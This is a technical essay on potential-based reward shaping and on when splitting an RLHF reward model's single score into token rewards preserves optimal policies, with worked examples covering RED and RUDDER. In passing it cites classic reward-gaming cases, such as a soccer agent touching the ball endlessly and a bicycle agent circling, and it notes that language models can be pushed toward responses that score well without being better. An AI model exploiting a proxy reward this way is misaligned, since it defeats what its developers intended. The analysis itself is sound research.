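# Potential-based reward shaping as a guarantee for redistributed token rewards

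## What is being split, and what would make a split safe?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the original ones so that the program learns faster. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that extra rewards of a certain form, called potential-based, leave the best behaviour unchanged. Researchers now apply this theorem to training language models, where a finished response receives a single score. They want to divide that score among the response's tokens (the words and word fragments that the model writes one at a time), and they cite the theorem as proof that the division does no harm.

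Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and fit another model, the reward model, to those judgements. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model, and the splitting happens in this step.

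### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning theory works on Markov decision processes, which consist of states, the actions available in each state, a rule that gives the next state, and a reward for every step. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) casts text generation in this form. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule appends it to the text. The process stops when the model writes an end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating the value of unfinished text, counts both endings as terminal states, in which no choice remains and no further reward can arrive.

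The prompt is x, the finished response is y, the state after t tokens is sₜ, and the next token the model writes is aₜ. So s₀ = x, and sₜ₊₁ is sₜ with aₜ appended.

The state has to include the whole text so far, because the latest word alone carries too little of the history. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a half-written sentence whose latest word is "brown".

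Transitions are deterministic. When a language model picks a token, it gets exactly that token, so all the randomness is in the choice, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) stresses. Each state contains its own history, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a terminal state at the end of every branch.

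Lambert also describes a coarser view, in which the entire response is one action with one reward. Plenty of training code works that way. Under this view there is only one step, so the reward can't be split, and claims about token rewards apply only to the token-level process.

Two more terms complete the setup. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible next token a probability in each state; a language model is a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over a response:

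G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … (up to the last token)

Here rₜ is the reward for token aₜ, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less later rewards count. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a row of five cells and a reward for entering the last one. With γ = 0, a learner has a reason to move towards the goal only when it is next to it. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route is best, and with γ = 1, a detour does not reduce the total reward. RLHF almost always uses γ = 1 because, according to Lambert, the score applies to the whole response, and discounting would arbitrarily weight tokens by position.

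### One score, at the last token

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number. Developers train it on pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The standard training loss is −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), where R is the reward model's score, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimizing this loss raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score for a given prompt, for example, leaves the loss unchanged.

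The network produces an output at every token, so the number could in principle come from any position. But as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) explains, each output depends only on the token at that position and the ones before it. Only the output at the last token can take the whole response into account, and it is the only output the loss uses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close study of one such training program, therefore takes the reward from the end-of-sequence token and treats the numbers at all other positions as invalid.

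Put into the decision process, this gives the sparse reward:

rₜ = R(x, y) if aₜ is the last token of the response, and rₜ = 0 otherwise.

Both Murphy and Chan et al. write the reward in essentially this form. Most training setups also subtract a KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, to discourage the model from moving away from a reference model. The example below omits this penalty.

### A response of two tokens

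Suppose that for some prompt every response has exactly two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the second token ends the response. With γ = 1, the reward model's scores produce these rewards:

| Response | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AD | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BC | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| BD | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best response is AC. But a policy has to specify an action for every state, including states that a good policy would never enter. The best policy writes A first, writes C after A, and would write D after B, because 0.6 is greater than 0.4.

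The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. If the policy flips a fair coin at each step, it earns 1.5 or 1.0 with equal chance after A, so V = 1.25 there. After B, V = 0.5, and at the prompt V is the average of the two, 0.875. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from writing token a in state s and then following the policy; for writing A at the prompt, it is 1.25. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a token is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Token A has an advantage of 1.25 − 0.875 = 0.375. Token D has an advantage of −0.25 after A and +0.1 after B, so whether D is a good token depends on what came before it.

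Murphy defines an optimal policy as one whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. There can be several optimal policies, but they all share the same values, written V*. A finite decision process always has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness, like the "A, then C, but D after B" rule above.

Some ways of splitting a score also use the reward model's scores for unfinished text. In the example, let these be 0.2 for the prompt alone, 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B.

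| State | V, coin-flip policy | V*, optimal policy | Reward model's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.875 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| After A | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| After B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The readings are poor forecasts of the final score. The reading after A is 0.9, yet every response that starts with A scores at least 1.0, so 0.9 is not the expected score under any policy. The example is deliberately built this way, and it is fairly realistic. Nikulkov tested ordinary reward models of seven sizes and makes by showing them only the first half of each of two responses and checking whether they ranked the preferred one higher. They did so 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On complete responses, the same models were right 84% to 94% of the time. Adding training terms that push each intermediate reading towards the final score raised the half-way accuracy to as much as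 88.9%, so reward models can give good intermediate readings, but standard ones do not.

### Why spread the score at all

Policy gradient methods, the usual training algorithms, sample a response and then nudge the probability of each of its tokens up or down in proportion to a measure of how well the response did. When the response gets a single score, a simple version uses that score minus an average score as the measure for every token.

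Suppose the coin-flip policy produces AD. The score is 1.0 and the average is 0.875, so both tokens get a push of +0.125. But the advantages are +0.375 for A and −0.25 for D, so the algorithm makes D more likely after A even though D was the worse choice there. This is a small example of the credit assignment problem, in which the total is right but is divided wrongly among the tokens. Further samples correct the error, since AC gives each of its tokens a push of +0.625 and C gains on D over time. But this correction takes extra samples, and a real response has far more than two tokens.

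Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical response lengths at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Many of these tasks replace the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer, but the response still receives a single number at the end. Software agents can produce even longer sequences. In one setup the survey cites, an attempt at a programming task averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang calls treating all tokens equally a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses, and counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that mainly aim to improve on it.

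In *SCAR*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute slow convergence, noisy gradient estimates and unstable training to the sparse reward. They redistribute the score, turning one score for a response into one reward per token or per stretch of text. They set the shares with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Chan and colleagues set them with the reward model's attention weights, the numbers inside the network that govern how much each token feeds into the score. In the example, any such rule might split AC's 1.5 into 1.0 for A and 0.5 for C.

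*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) argues that token rewards are unnecessary because the total reward for each response suffices, even when generation is modeled token by token. A derivation by Han and Hu supports this view. Replacing each token's advantage in the policy gradient with the response's whole score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the two versions differ in how noisy the estimate is from a limited number of samples.

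The sparse reward already defines the target completely, and a trainer with unlimited samples would need nothing else. People split the score to reach the same target sooner, so a split that changes the target has failed.

### The worry, and the meaning of "safe"

Designers can easily change a program's objective by accident when they add a reward. Murphy describes a soccer-playing program whose designers add a small reward for touching the ball, which seems like a sensible step towards scoring goals. The program can then earn the most reward by repeatedly touching the ball and letting go for as long as the game lasts.

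The two-token example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a trainer believes D is a helpful token and adds a bonus of 0.6 for it. AD now returns 1.6 and AC still returns 1.5, so the best policy under the new reward writes AD, even though the reward model scores it half a point lower than AC. A better learning algorithm would only make the model write the wrong response more reliably.

Chan and colleagues warn that a denser reward might lead to a policy that is suboptimal for the original reward. Policy invariance rules this out, because it means that the optimal policies are the same before and after the change of reward. A split is "safe" here if it has this property. Chan and colleagues claim the half that matters most in practice, that any policy optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the old. Cao and colleagues claim the converse as well.

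Returns can change without violating invariance. For example, adding 10 to the score of all four responses changes every return, but the best rule is still "A, then C, but D after B".

Whether a bonus changes the optimal policy can depend on the definition of "optimal" in borderline cases. Suppose the bonus is 0.3 for writing C after B. BC rises to 0.7, above BD at 0.6, but AC is still the best response by a wide margin. Chan and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that maximises the expected total reward, so a policy that always starts with A is still optimal whatever it would have written after B. Murphy's definition requires the best choice in every state, so the bonus has changed the optimal policy under that definition.

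Under either definition, safety depends only on how the redistributed reward relates to the original one, so a split can be safe even when the original reward is flawed. Lambert calls the reward model's score at best a proxy for what people want, and warns that training can push a language model into responses that score well without being better. If people shown the four responses would choose AD, the reward model has made a mistake, and a safe split will still lead the language model to AC.

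## What did Ng, Harada and Russell prove?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), published a year before the theorem, Randløv and Alstrøm tried to teach a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on part of every lap and lost none on the rest.

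*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) compares this failure to that of the soccer program that keeps touching the ball. In both cases, the designers rewarded progress but did not take the reward back when the program undid that progress.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just past the right-hand end. Each move between positions earns −1, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. With γ = 1, riding straight from the leftmost position to the goal returns 97. Suppose each move to the right between positions also earns a bonus of 3. A move right then earns 2 and a move left still earns −1, so going one step right and one step back adds 1 point. The straight ride now returns 106, a ride with one such round trip returns 107, and a ride with a hundred returns 206, so the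 rider always gains by making another round trip before finishing.

Subtracting 3 from the reward for each move to the left fixes the problem. The bonus then works like a change in height, since the rider gains reward by climbing and loses the same amount by coming down. The theorem generalises this fix.

### The statement

Let r(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Choose any function Φ that attaches a number to each state, and add this to the reward of every step:

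F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a potential-based term F to a reward r leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This sufficiency result holds for every transition rule, every original reward and every potential, including a badly chosen one. They also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, because no other kind of added term preserves the optimal policies in every decision process.

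The theorem requires Φ to be bounded when γ is below 1 and the process can run forever, meaning that the size of Φ never exceeds some fixed number. With finitely many states, every Φ is bounded. When γ = 1, according to Klassen, the process must have a final state that it cannot leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1. Text generation meets both conditions because the length limit stops every response. Φ should also be 0 wherever the process ends, since different values at different endings can change the optimum.

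### Why the extra terms cancel

For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, we can write down each step's shaping reward, discounted as in the return.

| Step | Discounted shaping reward |
|---|---|
| First | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| Second | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| Third | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |
| Total | γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) |

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, making this a telescoping sum. For a run of T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), regardless of the route between the first and last states.

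*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy with physics that the word "potential" suggests. In a conservative force field, such as gravity, the energy needed to move an object between two points is the same whichever path it takes.

The last-state term vanishes too. If the process ends, Φ is 0 there. If it runs forever with γ below 1, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and takes the term with it, provided that Φ is bounded. (A potential that doubled at every step would outgrow a discount of 0.9, which is why the theorem needs this condition.) What remains is

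shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀).

The same calculation works from any state. Start in s, take action a, and then follow some policy π. Every run that can follow loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the average loses it as well:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Here Q′ and V′ are the action value and state value of π under the shaped reward. The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action or the policy. The best action in s therefore stays the best, and a policy is optimal under the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal under the original reward, which proves sufficiency.

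Klassen presents the proof in another form, using the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal action values one step at a time:

Q*(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives the same equation with r + F in place of r and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. So the optimal action values for the shaped reward are Q* − Φ.

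The two-token example illustrates the identity. The potential Φ is the reward model's score for unfinished text and 0 at the end of every response.

| State | Next token | Q*, original reward | Φ of the state | Q*, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Prompt alone | B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After A | C | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| After A | D | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After B | C | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
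| After B | D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The best rule is still "A, then C, but D after B". The proof never needed the readings to be good forecasts.

Klassen points out that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies, because the identity holds for every policy. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best under the shaped reward is also 0.1 below the best under the original reward.

### Back to the loop

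Suppose the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0. With γ = 1, a move to the right earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move to the left earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore earns −2 in total, as it did before anyone added a bonus. The straight ride earns 2 + 2 + 2, then 100 − 9 = 91 for entering the goal. Its return is still 97, and adding a round trip lowers it to 95.

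When γ = 1, the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero, which is Parr's intuition for the theorem. When γ is below 1, this no longer holds for a single lap. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that a loop produces no shaping reward. Individual steps in a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

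Suppose a state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.9. A program that waits there for one step receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1. If it waits forever, it receives 1 at every step, and the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it moves straight to an ending, where the potential is 0, it receives 0 − (−10) = 10 at once. Waiting a while and then leaving also gives a discounted total of 10. The shaping gives the program no reason to wait, because the total is the same whatever it does.

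### Which potential to choose

Any potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but some help the learner much more than others. The 1999 paper suggests using the optimal value function, V*, or an estimate of it. If Φ = V*, the identity implies that the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward is V* − V* = 0. The learner then doesn't have to anticipate distant rewards and only has to pick the action with the best immediate reward.

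In the two-token example, V* is 1.5 at the prompt, 1.5 after A and 0.6 after B. With these as potentials, the shaped rewards are:

| State | Next token | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | A | 0 |
| Prompt alone | B | −0.9 |
| After A | C | 0 |
| After A | D | −0.5 |
| After B | C | −0.2 |
| After B | D | 0 |

Every correct token receives 0, and every mistake immediately receives a penalty equal to the full return it loses. Parr notes that with this shaping, value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates estimates of V, converges in a single pass if it starts from zero.

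Knowing V* requires solving the problem first, so in practice Φ has to be a guess. Ng and colleagues tested guesses on a grid where a program travels from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gave a reward of −1, and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 steps away had a potential of −10. They also tried half that potential. In a harder version, the program had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential estimated the remaining reward from the number of flags already collected. The abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* reports that potentials built from distances and subgoals can reduce learning time substantially.

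Parr warns that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, although it doesn't change the optimum. Wiewiora later showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning algorithms, a potential has the same effect on learning as a choice of starting Q-values.

### What "necessary" means

The necessity half of the theorem is that, for every F outside the potential form, adding F changes the optimum for at least one choice of transitions and rewards. In the abstract's wording, any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the decision process. The theorem does not determine how F behaves in any particular process.

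A construction shows why such a choice always exists. Suppose first that F depends on the action itself, and that two actions lead from the same state to the same next state. The original reward is 0.3 higher for the second action, but F is 0.6 higher for the first. Shaping therefore makes the first action better by 0.3.

Now suppose that F depends only on the two states, and write it F(s, s′). Let e be a final state after which no reward arrives, and compare two routes from s to e, one direct and one through another state u. The direct route collects F(s, e) in shaping reward, and the detour collects F(s, u) + γF(u, e). If these two amounts were equal for every s and u, we could rearrange the equation to get

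F(s, u) = F(s, e) − γF(u, e).

This is the potential form, with Φ(s) = −F(s, e). So if F is not of that form, there must be some s and u for which the shaping rewards on the two routes differ by some δ > 0. In a process where the only choice is between these two routes, the original reward can favour the route with less shaping reward by δ/2. Adding F then gives the other route δ more than this one, which makes the other route optimal.

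Whether a bonus for writing D changes the optimal policy depends on the particular rewards. A bonus of 0.6 changed the best response from AC to AD. A bonus of 0.4 would leave the optimal policy unchanged, because AD would rise only to 1.4, below AC's 1.5, and D was already the better token after B. The smaller bonus is still not a potential difference, because Φ is 0 at the end of every response and a potential would therefore have to give C and D the same extra reward after A. If the reward model had scored AD at 1.2 rather than 1.0, the 0.4 bonus would have changed the optimal policy. A trainer who knows that C beats D by 0.5 after A can add 0.4 to D without harm, but a trainer who knows that has little need for a bonus.

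According to Jenner and colleagues, the 1999 proof assumes that nothing is known about the transitions, so any action might lead from any state to any other. People usually know more, such as that a robot on a grid cannot jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition under the much weaker assumption that whenever two different states can follow s, two different actions can lead to them. Their proof covers γ below 1 and treats a finished process as one that stays in its final state forever.

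Text generation meets this assumption because each possible next token produces a different text. For text, their condition on F means that the discounted shaping rewards must add up to the same total for every response to a given prompt. If two responses received different totals, some reward model would give the response with the lower total a higher score, but by less than the difference between the totals, so shaping would reverse their ranking. The condition is necessary for shaping to be safe under every possible reward model, but a trainer has only one.

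The quantifier allows for methods that preserve the optimum without being limited to the classical potential form, and Bahrpeyma reviews several recent ones. One of them, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, uses the learner's own value estimates to correct each bonus, so that worse actions stay worse and equally good ones stay tied. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies. The theorem needs no such assumption because it concerns the decision process, not how a learner is trained on it.

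### Other changes that keep the optimum

The theorem concerns terms that someone adds to a reward without knowing the process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) instead fixes one process and characterises every change of reward that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

Positive scaling is the simplest. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by it, so the order of the policies stays the same. For instance, doubling all the scores in the two-token example doesn't change the best rule. Ng and colleagues mention positive scaling as a transformation familiar from utility theory. No fixed potential can reproduce this scaling for every reward, so scaling is a separate kind of safe change.

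The catalogue also includes "S′-redistribution", which applies when an action can lead to several next states by chance. A designer may raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, as long as the average for that action stays the same. The definition also allows any change to the rewards of transitions that cannot happen. Despite its name, S′-redistribution is unrelated to spreading a score over tokens, and it offers nothing useful for text, where transitions are deterministic.

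The widest category covers all the others. Let r be the old reward and r′ the new one. For text, the condition of Skalse and colleagues is that some function Ψ on the states satisfies

r′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under r. Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function for the new reward. The equality makes every action that was optimal before optimal again, and the strict inequality keeps all the others below it. Skalse and colleagues prove that the set of optimal policies stays the same under changes of this kind and under no others. Here "optimal" has the stricter sense, which requires the best choice in every state.

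This category allows some drastic changes. In the two-token example, the original scores could be replaced with rewards of 0.1 for writing A first, 1 for C after A, 1 for D after B, and 0 for everything else. The best rule would stay the same, with Ψ equal to 1.1 at the prompt, 1 after A and 1 after B. But the returns would now be 1.1 for AC, 1.0 for BD, 0.1 for AD and 0 for BC. Under the original scores, AD returned 1.0 and BD returned 0.6, so their order would reverse. A partly trained language model could therefore look much better or worse under the new reward than under the old one. To check the condition, the designer must already know which actions are optimal.

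Potential-based shaping preserves more than the optimum. Skalse and colleagues also show that, apart from changes to transitions no run can reach, only two kinds of reward change preserve all preferences between lotteries (gambles over whole runs): positive scaling, and potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state. A single prompt has only one starting state, so every potential meets that requirement. In the example, using the reward model's readings as the potential lowers all four returns by 0.2, to 1.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4, so the gaps between responses don't change.

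## When does a split of one score count as potential-based shaping?

The 1999 theorem concerns a reward that someone adds to the original one, whereas a split replaces the original. Subtracting the sparse reward from the split puts it into the theorem's terms. Let dₜ be the reward that the split gives to token aₜ. The added reward is then

Fₜ = dₜ − rₜ

For every token except the last, rₜ is 0, so Fₜ is dₜ. For the last token, Fₜ is dₜ minus the whole score R(x, y).

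A split is potential-based shaping if all of these Fₜ come from a single potential Φ that equals 0 wherever a response ends. For text with γ = 1, almost any reward can be written as a difference in Φ between consecutive states, so whether a split is safe or harmful depends only on whether Φ is 0 at the end of every response.

### Every prefix-only reward is a potential difference

On the bicycle, a rider can reach the second position by moving right once, or by moving right, left and right. With a bonus of 3 for every move to the right, the first route collects 3 and the second collects 6, so no single number attached to that position can equal the total bonus on both routes. In text, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so this problem doesn't arise.

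The running total can therefore serve as a potential. Set Φ(s₀) = 0, and let Φ(sₜ) be the sum of the added rewards for all the tokens before aₜ. Then

Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) = Fₜ

because the two sums differ by exactly one term. This only requires each reward to be prefix-only, meaning that one can compute it from the prompt and the tokens up to and including the one it rewards. If a reward also depended on later tokens, the running total would not be a function of the state.

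Other settings require adding the history to the state first. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a potential that depends on how often the learner has taken each action, so its proof begins by building a larger decision process whose states include those counts.

Harmful token rewards can also be written as Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). One example is the bonus of 0.6 for writing D, which made AD the best response. If Φ is 0.6 at the end of AD and BD and 0 everywhere else, the potential differences equal the bonus. So a proof that a token reward has this form does not by itself show that the reward is safe.

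In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) similarly observe, about bonuses that encourage a learner to explore, that any reward is already a potential difference at every step but the last. Their potential is minus the reward-to-go, so when γ = 1, the potential difference across a step is the reward-to-go before it minus the reward-to-go after it, which equals the reward for that step.

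### The sum over each response decides

At the end of a response, the running total is

Φ(end of y) = (sum of the token rewards dₜ) − R(x, y)

This number does not itself have to be 0. Subtracting the same constant from every potential leaves all the differences unchanged, so the endings only have to agree with one another. If Φ equals c(x) at the end of every response to prompt x, then Φ − c(x) is 0 at all of them and produces the same token rewards. The condition is therefore

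d₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … = R(x, y) + c(x), for every complete response y to x.

A prefix-only split that meets this condition is potential-based shaping, so the theorem guarantees it is safe. Conversely, shaping with a terminal potential of 0 lowers every return by Φ(s₀), so its token rewards add up to the score plus a constant, c(x) = −Φ(s₀). *HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on training a controller for the software around a language model, proves the same identity for potentials that end at 0. Its experiments use a potential of 0 everywhere, which leaves the whole reward at the end.

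The constant may differ between prompts because the language model does not choose its prompt, but it must not depend on anything the model writes. For example, a bonus of 0.01 per token adds 1 to a 100-token response and 3 to a 300-token response, so it favours longer responses.

A trainer can test this condition by taking several responses to one prompt and subtracting each response's score from the sum of its token rewards. If the results differ between responses, the split is not potential-based shaping. If they match, the split could still fail the condition, which covers every response the model could write. To test the prefix-only requirement, the trainer can change only the end of a response and check whether any earlier token's reward changes.

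A split that fails the test may still be safe for another reason. In the two-token example, doubled scores and the bonus of 0.4 for D both fail the test but are safe.

A split counts as potential-based shaping if the earlier tokens get rewards that depend only on the prefix and the last token gets whatever brings the total to R(x, y). Forbes and colleagues do the equivalent with exploration bonuses, giving them as usual and then subtracting everything given so far at the last step. Their proof assumes that each bonus is "future-agnostic", meaning it does not depend on later actions.

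### RED: paying for changes in the reading

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, pay each token the change it makes to the reward model's reading:

dₜ = R(prefix including aₜ) − R(prefix before aₜ)

Their method, also called RED, needs no extra training. It applies the reward model's existing output layer at every position, including the positions whose numbers standard training code ignores. In the two-token example, the readings are 0.2 for the prompt alone, 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B, so RED pays these rewards:

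| Response | First token | Second token | Total | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| AD | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| BC | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| BD | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Every total is 0.2 below the score. In general, the intermediate readings cancel and the total is R(x, y) − R(x, empty), where R(x, empty) is the reading for the prompt alone. Each token's reward also depends only on the text up to and including that token, so RED meets both conditions.

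RED's rewards equal the sparse reward plus a shaping term if Φ is the reading for each unfinished text and 0 at the end. Each token before the last gets no sparse reward, so it receives only Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), the change in the reading. The last token receives the score plus the shaping term, R(x, y) + 0 − Φ(sₜ), which is the final score minus the previous reading.

This match requires the potential to be 0 at the end of the response. Li and colleagues describe the potential as the reading for each prefix, and their proof does not state a terminal value. If the potential at the end were also the reading, C after A would receive 1.5 + 1.5 − 0.9 = 2.1. RED's formula gives it 0.6, which corresponds to a terminal potential of 0.

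The guarantee holds even when a reading is misleading. Suppose the reward model's reading after B were too high, at 1.1. B would then earn 0.9, more than A's 0.7. The next token's reward would offset the excess, because C after B would earn −0.7 and D would earn −0.5, so the totals for BC and BD would still be 0.2 and 0.4. A learner that maximises the return would still choose A, although one that maximises only the first reward would choose B.

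Li and colleagues also allow a mixture of the two rewards, with weight w on the RED reward and 1 − w on the sparse one. The mixture is shaping with the potential w × R(prefix), and the total is R(x, y) − wR(x, empty). With w = 0.5, for instance, every total is 0.1 below its score, and AC returns 1.4.

Their proof compares advantages. Under the coin-flip policy, A's advantage was 0.375 with the sparse reward. With RED, A's immediate reward is 0.7 and the average reward afterwards is 0.35, while the average return from the prompt is 0.675. Its advantage is therefore still 0.7 + 0.35 − 0.675 = 0.375. This equality requires exact values, but a training program has to estimate them.

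### Why RED's reward is still Markovian

The theorem's rewards have the form r(s, a, s′), so they may depend on both the previous state and the current one. Ng and colleagues describe the shaping term as a reward for transitions between states. Li and colleagues write that their reward violates the Markov property because it depends on both states, but the theorem allows that dependence.

In text generation, the state and the next token together determine both prefixes in RED's formula, so the reward depends only on those two and can be written as r(s, a). For example, writing A after the prompt earns 0.7 whether C or D follows.

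Their formula doesn't depend on the complete sequence, although they also write that their rewards do. Such a dependence would be an obstacle to the potential-based argument. Attention-based splits do have it, because the attention weights that Chan and colleagues use come from the finished response.

### RUDDER's route: equal returns

The idea that RED's rewards are non-Markovian comes from an older theory of redistribution, which offers another way to show that a redistribution is safe. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses "sequence-Markov decision processes", which have ordinary states and transitions but rewards that may depend on more than the current step. Two such processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return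 also matches for every sequence of states and actions.

Their theorem states that redistributing a delayed reward leaves a process's optimal policies unchanged. This is because redistribution preserves the total reward for every sequence, and therefore every policy's expected return from the start.

The theorem requires a fixed redistribution rule and equal totals, either exactly or on average for each sequence. The learning algorithms that Arjona-Medina and colleagues build on it assume γ = 1 and a process that ends. The researchers do not require prefix-only rewards. They treat "causal" redistributions, in which each expected reward depends only on what has happened so far, as a special case.

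The main difference between the theorems is that RUDDER's compares only whole returns from the start, while the shaping theorem compares the available actions in every state. A rule that assigned the entire score to the first token would satisfy RUDDER's theorem, because all four totals would be right. But the reward for A would then depend on the next token, and neither C nor D would receive any reward after A. If a split is prefix-only and its totals equal the scores, both theorems apply.

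Li and colleagues acknowledge that RED doesn't quite meet RUDDER's definition, because its totals are too low by the prompt's reading. They argue that this does no harm because that reading doesn't depend on the response. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that their definition extends to any strictly increasing change of the expected return, such as subtracting a constant. A trainer who wants exact equality can set the prompt's potential to 0. The reward is then 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, the rewards for the second token stay the same, and the totals are exactly 1.5, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6.

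Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that potential-based shaping is a special case of redistribution, and they give two ways to make the totals equal. The first sets the potential to 0 at both ends, which works for text. The second subtracts a constant from all the potentials, but this fails at γ = 1. Their formula for the constant divides by 1 − γᵀ, where T is the number of steps, and this is zero when γ = 1. No other constant would work either, because subtracting the same constant from every potential leaves the differences between them unchanged.

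### The best redistribution, and what it needs

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected future reward is always zero, so that a learner only has to average immediate rewards. They prove that this happens when each reward is, on average, the change in the expected final score under the current policy. For the coin-flip policy, the expected score is 1.25 after A and 0.5 after B:

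| State | Next token | RUDDER's optimal redistribution | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | A | 1.25 | 0.7 |
| Prompt alone | B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After A | C | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| After A | D | −0.25 | 0.1 |
| After B | C | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| After B | D | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After A, the optimal redistribution gives 0.25 for C and −0.25 for D, so the average future reward is zero. Under RED, the average is 0.35, because the reading of 0.9 is that far below the expected score of 1.25. After B, the reading happens to equal the expected score, so the two columns agree. The gap between C and D is the same under both schemes in every state, so both are safe.

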